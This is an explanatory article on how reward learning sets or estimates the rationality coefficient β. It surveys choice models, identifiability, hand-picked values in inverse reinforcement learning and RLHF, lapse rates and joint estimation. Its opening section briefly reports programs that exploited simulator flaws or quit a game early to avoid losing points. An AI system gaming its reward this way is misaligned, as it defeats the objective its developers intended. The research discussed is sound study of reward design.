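# Methods for setting or estimating the rationality coefficient in reward learning

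## What the rationality coefficient is and why choices alone do not reveal it

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program estimates what a person wants from what that person does. The estimate is a reward function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person likes better. Engineers then train a robot or a language model to reach outcomes with high reward, usually by reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Reward functions that engineers write themselves often go wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions programs that scored well by exploiting flaws in a simulator, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

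Early reward learning methods used demonstrations. A person steers a robot arm or drives a car, and an algorithm searches for a reward function under which that behaviour would have been a good choice. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it works backwards from behaviour to reward. It requires a person who can do the task well, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

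Comparisons are easier for the person, who only has to pick the better of two outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on answers from several language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the information might be out of date. The annotator (a person who compares or rates outputs to supply training data) preferred the second answer. Picking between two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, so developers of language models collect such judgements in bulk and fit a reward function to them. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

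Demonstrations and comparisons both contain mistakes. Drivers brake late, and annotators misread answers or click the wrong button. An algorithm that assumed perfect choices would find no reward function that fits someone who preferred A to B on Monday and B to A on Tuesday, because none can rank each above the other. Reward learning therefore needs a model of human choice that allows for mistakes.

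### The choice model

The usual model fits demonstrations and comparisons alike. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each piece of behaviour as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison the options are the two outcomes on display. In a demonstration they are all the courses of action the person could have taken, although nobody ever lists them. Switching a robot off counts too, because the person could have let it run. The probability of choosing option c is then

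P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / [sum of exp(β · r(c′)) over all options c′]

where r is the reward and β is the rationality coefficient, a single number that governs how closely choices follow the reward. This is the Boltzmann choice model. With only two options, A and B, it becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [r(A) − r(B)]))

The formula is simpler on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of about 1, and 88% about 2. In the Bradley-Terry model

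log-odds of choosing A over B = β · [r(A) − r(B)]

and almost everything that follows comes from this line.

The Boltzmann formula can be derived in more than one way. If a person perceives the reward of each option with some random error, picks whichever option looks best, and the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side), then the person's choices follow the formula exactly. In this derivation, β is large when the errors are small compared with the differences in reward. Economists often use the scale of the error, 1/β, instead, as Liu (2026) does in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*. Jeon, Milli and Dragan derive the formula differently, by considering a person who settles on average for something within a certain distance of the best reward. If one assumes nothing else about that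 person's choices, the Boltzmann formula follows, and a person who tolerates a larger shortfall has a lower β.

Neither derivation shows that people choose this way, and the model does not account for systematic biases such as a liking for whichever answer comes first. The model is still the common starting point. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the usual practice as treating β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback, and proposes varying β from one comparison to the next.

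### What the values of β mean

The table gives the probability that a person picks the better of two options, for two sizes of reward difference.

| β | Reward difference of 1 | Reward difference of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 73.1% |

At β = 0, the person picks at random, so the choices carry no information about the reward. In the limit of infinite β, the person always takes the best option, so each choice implies that the chosen option has at least as much reward as every other. Under that assumption, a single mistake can rule out the true reward function.

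Setting the rationality coefficient β to 1 means measuring reward in units of log-odds, so when two options differ by one unit, the expected choice rate for the better one is 73%. It does not imply any particular level of human competence. Most language-model training sets β to 1 implicitly by leaving it out of the formula.

With three or more options, a higher β does not always make every inferior option less likely. Helzner (2026) proves in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* that the probability of choosing an option slightly worse than the best one rises with β and then falls. If the options are worth 0, 0.8 and 1, the middle one has a 33% chance of being chosen at β = 0, about 37% at β = 2 and about 2% at β = 20. Someone who often picks the second-best option may therefore be fairly careful, so counting how often a person misses the best option is a poor substitute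 for fitting the model.

### Why only the product of β and reward matters

In the table, a choice rate of 73% appears both at β = 1 with a reward difference of 1 and at β = 10 with a difference of 0.1. The log-odds are 1 in both cases, because β and the reward difference enter the formula only as a product. An annotator who picks A over B 73 times in 100 may therefore be judging a large difference noisily or a small one precisely. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) describes the same ambiguity in two-player competitive games, where a highly rational player in a low-stakes game behaves exactly like an irrational player in a high-stakes one.

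Every standard way of fitting the model leaves this ambiguity. The most common is maximum likelihood, which picks the β and reward function that give the highest probability (the likelihood) to the answers people gave. For the annotator above, the likelihood is highest where the product of β and the reward difference is about 1. Every pair of values with that product fits equally well, so the likelihood has a flat ridge instead of a single peak. More answers narrow the ridge but do not shorten it, so they determine the product more precisely without separating β from the reward difference.

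A Bayesian method starts from a prior, which assigns each candidate a plausibility before any answers come in, and multiplies it by the likelihood to get an updated plausibility. The exact calculation is often computationally impractical for rich reward functions, so much of the literature uses maximum likelihood instead. A prior yields a definite estimate of β here, but the prior alone determines where on the ridge that estimate falls. If a researcher initially thinks one point on the ridge is twice as plausible as another, the ratio will still be two to one after a million answers.

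Choices determine even less about the rewards if β can differ between pairs of options. Suppose A beats B with log-odds of 1, B beats C with log-odds of 1, and A beats C with log-odds of 2. With a single β, the reward gap between A and B must equal the gap between B and C, although the scale of the rewards remains unknown. With a separate β for each pair, rewards of 10, 1 and 0 fit equally well, with coefficients of 1/9 for A against B, 1 for B against C and 0.2 for A against C. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) generalizes this result to a model in which people may also lean towards one option for reasons unrelated to reward. Any reward function can then fit the comparisons, and the paper concludes that neither a prior, nor a larger neural network, nor more comparisons of the same kind can solve the problem alone.

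Rewards are also ambiguous in a second way, which is easy to confuse with the scale. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the differences between rewards, and so does not change choices, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Researchers remove this ambiguity by convention, for example by setting one option's reward to zero. This convention does not determine β, because multiplying all rewards by ten leaves that reward at zero.

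Even if the rationality coefficient β were known exactly, demonstrations alone would still not reveal a person's reward. People who act over many steps care about what each action leads to, so the odds between two actions depend on their long-run values. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that choice frequencies fix only the differences between those values. To recover a reward from these differences, a researcher must also know how heavily the person discounts the future and what the person expects each action to bring about. (The paper uses β for the discount factor, as is common in economics, rather than for the rationality coefficient.)

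The missing scale does not affect how two answers are ranked, since every point on the ridge gives the same order. It matters when the reward is weighed against something else. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives the usual training objective for language models as the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If all rewards are multiplied by ten, the penalty counts for a tenth as much relative to the reward, so the trained model drifts further. A developer can retune the penalty to compensate, but this does not work when the data come from several sources, such as a careful annotator and a careless one, because the ratio of their coefficients determines how much each answer should count.

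### What can fix the scale

To estimate β, a researcher needs both the choices and a scale anchor, which is any fact or convention that fixes the size of rewards.

The most direct way to estimate β is to use a known reward. In a calibration task, the researcher tells the person which reward to pursue, which leaves β as the only unknown. Suppose the person picks the better of two options 73% of the time, and their rewards differ by 0.1. The log-odds of that choice are about 1, so β is about 1 divided by 0.1, or 10. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimate β this way in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. The choices then identify β itself, per unit of the stated reward, provided that some of the options differ in value. Kaufmann, Weng and their co-authors object that nobody can supply a known reward for most tasks, and that people would hardly need reward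 learning for tasks where they could.

The researcher can instead fix the size of the unknown reward by convention. Helzner sets the worst consequence to 0 and the best to 1, while Virk and colleagues fix the norm of the reward parameters, which is the length of the vector of feature weights. Either rule picks out one point on the ridge and makes β identifiable in the chosen units, but the estimate means little outside them. If the true norm is 5 and the researcher assumes 1, a true β of 0.5 comes out as 2.5, although the relative weights of the features stay correct. Helzner compares coefficients only within one experimental design because the range from 0 to 1 may cover trivial consequences in one study and grave ones in another.

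The last kind of anchor is a reference person or group. Suppose two trainers share one reward function and compare the same pair, and the first picks A 73% of the time and the second 88%. Their log-odds are about 1 and 2. Dividing the second by the first cancels the reward difference, so the second trainer's β is about twice the first's, whatever the rewards are. Yamagata et al. use this in *Relatively Rational* to recover ratios of β without calibration data. Setting the first trainer's β to 1 is only a convention, and the ratio cannot be used to tell whether both trainers are careless. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, apply a related idea to annotators' characteristics. They write β as a weighted sum of terms such as age or education and fix the weight of one term at 1. Their β can also be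 negative, for annotators who tend to prefer the worse answer. Fixing the norm or range of the rewards is then not enough, because negating the reward function and every β leaves all choices unchanged, so the model also needs an assumption about which annotators have a positive β.

Even when the rewards are known, the estimate of β may not be finite. If a person answers ten questions without a mistake, each with a reward difference of 1, the likelihood of those answers is about 0.61 at β = 3 and above 0.999 at β = 10. It keeps rising towards 1 as β grows, so no finite β maximizes it. A prior on β keeps the estimate finite until the person makes a mistake.

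Once the rewards have a fixed scale, β determines how much each answer, even a mistaken one, changes a learning algorithm's estimate of the reward. Suppose the algorithm is comparing two reward functions, one in which A is better than B by 1 and one in which B is better by 1. A single choice of B multiplies the odds of the second by exp(β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 148 at β = 5. If the person preferred A but clicked the wrong button, an algorithm that assumes β = 5 puts almost all its probability on the wrong reward function after that one mistake. For this reason, Ghosal, Zurek and their co-authors advise erring on the low side when a good estimate is unavailable.

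## Values fixed by hand, from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to RLHF

The simplest way to set the rationality coefficient β is to choose a number and keep it. Most reward learning does this, often by leaving β out of the formula. Only some methods can compensate automatically for a wrong value.

### The confidence parameter in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proposed a way of learning from demonstrations that tolerates mistakes. Earlier algorithms looked for a single reward function to explain an expert's behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir objected that many usually fit, so they calculated how plausible each was.

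Their expert moves between states, such as the rooms of a dungeon in an adventure game, and picks an action in each. Every state has a reward between −Rmax and Rmax. The long-run value of an action, written Q*, is the total reward the expert can expect after taking it and then behaving optimally, with later rewards counting for less. The probability that the expert takes action a in state s is proportional to

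exp(α · Q*(s, a))

This is the Boltzmann choice model with long-run value in place of reward, so α plays the role of β. Ramachandran and Amir define α as how confident the observer is in the expert's ability to choose high-value actions. They note in a footnote that the calculation should strictly treat α as another variable, but they use a plain parameter for simplicity.

Like β, α determines how much each observation counts. If one reward function makes the expert's action better than the only alternative by 1 and another makes it worse by 1, five observations of that action change the odds from even to about 1.6 to 1 in favour of the first function when α is 0.1, and to about 148 to 1 when α is 1.

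The limit Rmax sets the scale of the rewards. Long-run values grow in proportion to the rewards, so under a uniform prior over rewards within the limit, only the product of α and Rmax matters. A researcher who picks Rmax by hand has therefore partly determined the effect of α. Ramachandran and Amir also offer a prior that doesn't require specifying Rmax. Under that prior, α only changes the units of the estimated rewards.

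Ramachandran and Amir prove that their algorithm runs fast if Rmax shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of states. The rewards can be scaled back up afterwards without changing the best policy, so they argue that this condition is harmless. But if α stays the same while the rewards shrink, the expert in the model becomes almost random. With 1,000 states, an Rmax of 1/1,000, α = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the log-odds between two actions can never exceed 0.02, so the expert would pick the better one at most 50.5% of the time. Raising α in step with the number of states would make the expert competent again, but the proof would no longer guarantee a fast algorithm.

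Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using two kinds of simulated expert. One learned by trial and error and stopped short of the best policy, and the other planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. Neither followed the Boltzmann formula, yet the Bayesian method recovered rewards and policies more accurately than an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell. This is some evidence that the method can work even when its model of the expert's mistakes is wrong. Ramachandran and Amir do not give the value of α they used or compare several values, so the experiments do not show how much the results depended on that choice.

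### Why maximum-entropy methods need no coefficient

A year later, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues removed the parameter in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). To predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, they described each route by 22 features, such as the miles of interstate and the number of hard left turns. They took a route's reward to be a weighted sum of its features, θ · f, where θ is the list of weights.

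Many probability distributions over routes have the same average features as the routes the drivers took. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the most evenly spread, because any other would favour some routes without support from the data. The resulting probability of a route is proportional to

exp(θ · f)

which is the Boltzmann choice model without β. Putting a β back in would change nothing. If β were 10, the best-fitting weights would be a tenth as large, and every route would have the same probability as before. The weights absorb the coefficient because nothing limits their size. The noise in the drivers' choices still affects the result, since it determines how large the weights are. Drivers who almost always choose the same kind of road produce large weights, and erratic drivers produce small ones.

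After fitting the weights, Ziebart and colleagues converted them to seconds to make them readable. They set the scale by assuming that interstate driving happens at 65 miles per hour, so that a mile of interstate takes about 55 seconds. This conversion divides all the weights by a common factor, which cancels whatever β they contained. The fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds that the researchers estimated for each road segment would therefore have been the same if every weight had been half as large.

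The data came from 25 drivers and covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The method, which did not require anyone to choose a β, was tested on 7,403 trips held out of the fit. The predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for a prediction that drivers take the fastest route.

Ziebart and colleagues also tested a version of Ramachandran and Amir's choice model, again without a coefficient, and it did slightly worse, at 77.3%. The two models differ in what counts as one choice. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them begin with the same turn. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third of the probability. The action-based model first splits the probability equally between the two opening turns, so one route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. A β estimated under one model may therefore not suit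 the other, even for the same driver.

In practice the weights are rarely completely free. The algorithm that Ziebart and colleagues used to fit them regularizes them toward small values, which helps when data are scarce. A smaller β would need larger weights, so lowering β has the same effect as strengthening the regularization. A researcher who tunes the regularization strength against held-out data is therefore in effect tuning β too.

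### Robots whose reward weights have a limited size

Robotics researchers often fix the size of the reward weights, which makes the choice of β matter. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) had a person steer a robot through a task, then repeatedly choose the better of two motions that the robot proposed. The reward was a weighted sum of features, such as the distance of the robot's gripper from its goal, and the weight vector could have a length of at most 1.

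Because the weight vector's length is capped at 1, the weights cannot grow to compensate for a β that is too low. They could shrink to compensate for one that is too high, but the prior favors longer vectors. Palan and colleagues treat all weight vectors within the limit as equally likely, and with the four features in their driving task, about 94% of those vectors are longer than 0.5. Choosing β therefore means assuming how reliable the person is, relative to the scale of the features.

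Palan and colleagues set β to 0.1 for demonstrations and 5 for comparisons. They give two reasons for the lower value for demonstrations. Steering a robot arm with many joints is difficult, so demonstrations are often poor, whereas comparing two finished motions is easy. People may also want a robot to behave differently from themselves, and the paper cites a finding that people do not want their autonomous cars to drive as aggressively as they do. Neither reason explains why the gap should be fifty-fold. Palan and colleagues report that they did minimal tuning and kept the values constant across experiments unless otherwise noted. Using the same β for driving and for landing a spacecraft assumes that a unit of reward has the same effect on human accuracy in both tasks, although the features have different units.

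The low value for demonstrations also keeps them from overwhelming the evidence that follows, so it would be a mistake to read it as a measurement of how badly people steer robots. The Boltzmann choice model divides by a sum over all the motions the person could have produced. Palan and colleagues leave this sum out, so a demonstration favours any weights that give it a high reward. If two candidate weight vectors differ by 10 in the reward they give a demonstration, the odds between them change by a factor of 2.7 at β = 0.1. At β = 5 the factor would be about 5 × 10²¹, and a single demonstration would effectively decide between them.

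Several of the same researchers extended this work in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020). They set β to 0.02 for demonstrations and left it out for comparisons, which makes it 1. The ratio is again fifty to one, but both values are a fifth of the earlier ones. The two sets of values describe the same person only if the features are also five times as large in the later paper. Yet both papers report the same first experiment and result. After one demonstration and 10 comparisons, the algorithm had learned as much as it did from 30 comparisons alone in the driving task, 35 in the landing task and 20 in the robot-arm task.

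That experiment hints that one value of β does not suit every task. Starting from three demonstrations instead of one helped in the driving and landing tasks but slowed learning in the robot-arm task. Palan and colleagues attribute this to poorer demonstrations, because demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm. Their β of 0.1 weighted those demonstrations as heavily as the good ones, and a lower value for the arm would have limited the slowdown.

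The other tests could not reveal a badly chosen β. In the simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, artificial users answered comparisons according to the choice model that the learning algorithm assumed, with the same coefficient, so the results show that the method works when β is right. Both teams also scored only the direction of the learned weights, not their length. Palan and colleagues studied 15 real people, who preferred a robot trained on one demonstration and 15 comparisons to one trained on five demonstrations. Many participants struggled with the keyboard controls, which supports a lower β for demonstrations. The researchers did not measure how noisy any participant's choices were, and experiments comparing a default β with a fitted one came later.

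A hand-picked β also affects which questions the robot asks. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that is learning how fast to merge and asks whether the person would prefer 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The answer would halve the range of possible speeds, but nobody can tell the two options apart. Their algorithm therefore looks for questions whose answers it cannot predict but the person can give confidently. Suppose two reward functions are equally plausible, and one favours option A by 1 while the other favours option B by 1. If β is 1, the answer gives 0.16 bits of information, out of the 1 bit needed to identify the right reward function. If β is 5, it gives 0.94 bits. An algorithm that overestimates β will ask hard questions and give the answers too much weight.

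The algorithm stops when the information it expects from the best question falls below the cost of asking, so β also affects how long the session lasts. In studies with 15 and 12 participants, people rated these questions as easier than those from an older method that did not consider whether the person could answer. Both methods assumed β = 1, so the improvement came from the way of choosing questions, and the studies did not test whether 1 was the right value.

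### Video clips and the 10% lapse rate

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the hand-written features with a neural network. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the clip in which better things happened. One network learned to predict reward from their choices, while another learned to act to earn that reward. With about 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on a set of simulated robot tasks.

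Christiano and colleagues fit the network with the Bradley-Terry model and no β. A clip's reward is the sum of the rewards the network predicts for its steps. Nothing fixes the scale of those predictions, so they include β, as the taxi drivers' weights did.

Christiano and colleagues then normalize the predicted rewards before using them for training, shifting them to an average of zero and rescaling them to a fixed standard deviation. The standard deviation is 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the Atari games, where they call the scale arbitrary. This step removes any trace of β from the size of the rewards. The new scale still matters because training also gives the agent a small bonus for varied behaviour, and larger rewards make that bonus less important. They note that they could equally have adjusted the bonus and the learning rate instead. They also average the predictions of several networks,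 normalizing each network's predictions first so that the one with the largest scale doesn't dominate.

Their other departure from the plain model is a lapse rate, the share of answers that the model treats as random whatever the options are. They set it to 10%. A random answer is right half the time, so the choice probability becomes

P(A over B) = 0.9 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])) + 0.05

and always lies between 5% and 95%. They reason that people make some errors at a constant rate, however large the difference in reward. An annotator whose finger slips will click the wrong clip even when the right one is obvious.

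The table shows how the lapse rate changes the effect of an unexpected answer, meaning a choice of the option with the lower predicted reward. The "pull" is the slope of the training loss, which measures how strongly one such answer pushes the algorithm to narrow or reverse the gap in predicted reward.

| Predicted gap in log-odds | Probability of the unexpected answer, no lapses | With 10% lapses | Pull, no lapses | Pull with 10% lapses |
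|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 29.2% | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 9.3% | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 5.6% | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0% | 1.00 | 0.001 |

If the model has no lapse term, an unexpected answer pulls harder the more confident the network is, up to a maximum of 1. Adding a lapse term makes the pull fade as the gap grows, because a slip becomes the more likely explanation. It also limits how far one answer can change the odds between two reward functions. In the earlier example of a mistaken click at β = 5, the factor falls from 148 to about 17, and no single answer can change the odds by more than a factor of 19, which is 95% divided by 5%.

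Lowering β cannot set a minimum error rate, because the probability of an unexpected answer still falls toward zero as the reward difference grows. To leave a 5% chance of error at a reward difference of 10, β would have to fall from 1 to about 0.29. At a difference of 1, the model would then predict that a person picks the better option only 57% of the time instead of 73%. Allowing for slips in easy comparisons this way would discard much of the information in difficult ones.

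The same protection slows correction when the network itself is wrong. If the network gives the worse of two clips a much higher reward, training treats the annotator's correct answers as probable errors, and they barely change the network. At a reward gap of 10, the gradient from one correct answer is about a thousandth of what it would be without the lapse rate, and the network could need a great many such answers to recover.

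Christiano and colleagues did not measure the 10% lapse rate. They mention that their modifications to the basic method, including this one, helped in early experiments. They later tested six changes to the method, such as dropping the averaging over several networks, but did not test removing the lapse rate. Those tests also used an artificial annotator that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. The right lapse rate for such an annotator is zero, so testing the lapse rate under the same conditions could not have shown whether 10% suits people. The comparison with real contractors gives only a rough indication of that. On the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as the artificial ones to equally useful, and on most Atari games they led to similar or slightly worse results. Christiano and colleagues suggest human error, disagreement between contractors and an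 uneven pace of work as possible reasons for the gap in the games.

### Why language models can leave β at 1

Reward models for language models use the same loss. In the standard recipe, described in a 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues, developers take a trained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. That number is a weighted sum of the features the model computes for a prompt and its answer (4,096 features in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model). Developers then adjust the whole network to fit people's comparisons. Nothing limits the size of the output, so the network absorbs β here too.

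Liu and colleagues write that practitioners either impose a normalization or use the model only for the rankings it implies. Rankings are enough if the developer generates several answers and keeps the best. Training a language model on the reward also uses the size of the differences between rewards, and β reappears in several places.

The first is the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Developers set its strength with a positive number τ and measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which captures how far one probability distribution is from another. The language model that strikes the best possible balance between reward and penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

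(probability under the starting model) · exp(r / τ)

This is again a Boltzmann formula, with 1/τ in place of β. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to produce answers A and B, and annotators prefer A 73% of the time, so the fitted reward gap is 1. With τ = 1, the trained model produces A 2.7 times as often as B. With τ = 0.1, it produces A about 22,000 times as often.

If the annotators wanted the same things but were twice as consistent, their β would double, the fitted gap would become 2, and the ratio at τ = 1 would rise from 2.7 to 7.4. Retuning τ compensates for this, but a developer who copies τ from another project implicitly assumes that its annotators had the same β.

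Normalizing the rewards before training, as Christiano and colleagues did, removes this dependence, but it also gives the rewards the same spread whether the annotators were careful or clicked nearly at random. A reward model fitted mostly to noise therefore influences training as strongly as a good one.

Label smoothing, a common remedy for overconfident classifiers, changes the scale. A developer who applies 5% smoothing trains the reward model as though each answer had a 5% chance of being reversed. A lapse rate of 10% also makes 5% of answers wrong, but it has the opposite effect on the fitted gap.

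| Share of annotators who choose A | Fitted gap, plain model | With a 10% lapse rate | With 5% label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 73% | 0.99 | 1.13 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.83 | 1.82 |
| 95% | 2.94 | no finite value | 2.25 |

A developer who uses a lapse rate attributes part of the disagreement to slips and so infers a stronger preference than the answers alone suggest. Label smoothing adds disagreement to the data, which makes the inferred preference weaker. Both methods change large gaps by a bigger factor than small ones, so no single change in β, which would multiply every gap equally, could undo the effect. Label smoothing prevents very large gaps from forming, since even unanimous annotators produce a gap of only 2.94, but it does not cap the influence of an unexpected answer.

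### Annotators who differ in noise

A network can absorb β only if the same β applies to all the data. Developers usually pool comparisons from many people, and Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy and heterogeneous across annotators. Suppose half the annotators have β = 3 and half have β = 0.3, and both groups judge every pair. On average, they choose the better answer 76% of the time when the true reward difference is 1 and 86% of the time when it is 3. A model that assumes β = 1 for everyone fits these rates with reward differences of about 1.2 and 1.8. The order is right, but the larger difference is only one and a half times the smaller instead of three times. Adjusting τ cannot correct this, because τ rescales all differences by the same factor.

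The ranking can also be wrong if the two groups judge different pairs. Suppose answers B, A and C to the same prompt are worth 0, 1 and 2. The careful annotators compare A with B and choose A 95% of the time. The careless ones compare C with B and choose C 65% of the time. Nobody compares A with C. A reward model that assumes β = 1 for everyone assigns rewards of about 3 to A and 0.6 to C, so it ranks A above C although C is the best answer. More comparisons of the same kind would only make the model more certain of this ranking. Agreement rates between annotators can be used to estimate the average noise, but using that average for everyone would leave the ranking unchanged.

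The same difficulty arises in the robot studies, which use two kinds of feedback. Even if Palan and colleagues had let the weights grow freely, the fifty-to-one ratio between the coefficients for comparisons and demonstrations would still have determined which source prevailed when they disagreed. Similarly, a developer who knows only that the careful annotator's coefficient is ten times the careless one's can rank A, B and C correctly.

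## Estimating the coefficient and the reward together when the reward scale is fixed

A researcher can estimate β and the reward from the same choices. Choices determine only the product of β and the reward, so the researcher must first fix the reward's scale. A common convention is to give the worst outcome a reward of 0 and the best a reward of 1. β then describes how reliably a person chooses the best outcome over the worst.

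### A worked example

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two of three holidays, A, B and C. A is the worst and C the best, so we set r(A) = 0 and r(C) = 1. If the person picks C over A 95% of the time, the log-odds are 2.94. The reward difference is 1, so β is also 2.94. If the person picks B over A 80% of the time, the log-odds are 1.39. These equal β times r(B), so r(B) is 1.39 / 2.94, or about 0.47.

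Two rates determine two unknowns exactly, so they cannot show whether the model is right. The choice between B and C can test it, since the model with these values predicts that the person will pick C about 83% of the time. If the actual rate is 60%, no pair of values for β and B's reward can fit all three rates.

Once the scale is fixed, a wrong β distorts the estimated rewards. Suppose the researcher collects the same number of answers on each pair, finds rates of 95%, 80% and 83%, and sets β to 10. The rewards cannot shrink to compensate, because the gap between A and C must stay at 1. The best-fitting reward for B drops from 0.47 to about 0.36.

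An unreliable estimate for the anchor pair causes a similar problem, because every other reward is divided by it. If the person happened to pick C over A 92 times in 100 instead of 95, β would be 2.44 and r(B) would be 0.57. If they picked C 98 times, β would be 3.89 and r(B) would be 0.36.

People make the fewest mistakes when comparing the best and worst outcomes, so a direct comparison between them can be a poor way to measure β. If β were 10, a person would have a 96% chance of answering 1,000 such questions without a mistake. The researcher could instead add nine outcomes between A and C, spaced 0.1 apart in reward, and compare neighbours. The person would pick the better of each pair 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1, and the ten log-odds would add up to the β of 10. With 100 answers per pair, again 1,000 in all, the standard error of the β estimate would be about 0.7.

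### Utilities from choices between gambles

Chen and Liu (2026) apply this approach to choices between gambles over money. They measure noise by 1/β and call reward "utility", as economists do. They start from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that a person whose preferences between gambles satisfy four consistency conditions acts as though maximizing expected utility. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities.

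Gambles help to separate β from the reward. If the person chooses between holiday B for certain and a ticket with a 47% chance of C and otherwise A, both options are worth 0.47, so the person picks each half the time, whatever β is. The ticket that produces an even split therefore gives the reward of B without requiring β. β determines how quickly the split changes as the ticket improves. With an 80% chance of C, the person in the example would pick the ticket 72% of the time.

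In Chen and Liu's model, payoffs run from $0, with a utility of 0, to $100,000, with a utility of 1. They do not assume a formula for the utility curve between those points. They look for the curve and the β that maximize the log-likelihood

−[sum of log(1 + exp(−β · [U(chosen) − U(rejected)])) over all comparisons]

where U is the expected utility of a gamble. This is the Bradley-Terry model with gambles as the options.

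The search covers infinitely many curves, but the likelihood depends on the curve only at payoffs that occur in the gambles, so straight lines between those points fit the answers as well as any other shape. The remaining unknowns are β and a finite list of utilities, each of which is multiplied by β. Chen and Liu therefore solve for the products, v = β · u. The log-likelihood is concave in v, so a solver can't get stuck on a lesser peak. Since the utility of $100,000 is 1, the fitted v at that payoff is β, and dividing the other values of v by β gives their utilities. The same steps turned log-odds of 2.94 and 1.39 into a β of 2.94 and a reward of 0.47 in the holiday example.

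Chen and Liu's accuracy guarantees cover only the product β · u, because only the convention about $0 and $100,000 separates utility from noise.

They also restrict the shape of the curve, using what they call structural preference information. More money must never be worse, the slope cannot exceed a set limit, and the curve must be concave, so that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. Concavity expresses risk aversion. For example, it implies that $50,000 for certain is worth at least as much as an even chance of $100,000 or nothing, so the utility of $50,000 is at least 0.5. These restrictions exclude many curves that would fit the answers only because of noise.

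Even with this convention, the estimate is unique only if the questions vary enough. If the gambles contain 50 different payoffs, including $0, there are 49 unknown values of v. Chen and Liu prove that the estimate is unique if at least 49 of the questions are linearly independent and the fitted β is above zero. Repeating one question many times gives a precise value for only one combination of utilities.

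### How accurate the estimates were

Chen and Liu tested the method on a simulated person who follows the model exactly. This person is strongly risk-averse, with a utility of about 0.45 for $10,000 and 0.95 for $50,000. The true β is 0.1, so the person picks $100,000 over nothing just 52.5% of the time. They used random gambles with up to three payoffs each and averaged each result over 30 runs.

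One experiment compared questions that vary enough to determine every utility with questions that do not. The gambles contained 200 different payoffs. The table gives the largest error in β · u at any payoff.

| Number of comparisons | Questions that leave gaps | Questions that determine every utility |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.481 | 0.407 |
| 400 | 0.384 | 0.288 |
| 700 | 0.290 | 0.195 |
| 1,000 | 0.236 | 0.154 |

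Well-chosen questions needed 400 answers to match what the others achieved with 700. But the errors are large in both columns. The true values of β · u lie between 0 and 0.1, so a researcher who skipped the experiment and assumed completely random answers would be off by at most 0.1. After 1,000 answers, the largest error of the joint estimate was still above 0.1.

The simulated person's extremely noisy answers explain much of this. Even if all 1,000 questions had been a choice between $100,000 and nothing, the standard error of β would have been about 0.06, when the true value was 0.1. Real people are much more consistent. Chen and Liu cite evidence that people make the same choice in 75% to 85% of repeated risky decisions, whereas their simulated person would repeat an answer only about 50% of the time. For the person in the holiday example, 1,000 answers on the anchor pair would give β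 to within about 5%. The method may therefore need far fewer answers from real people than the table suggests, but Chen and Liu did not test it on real people.

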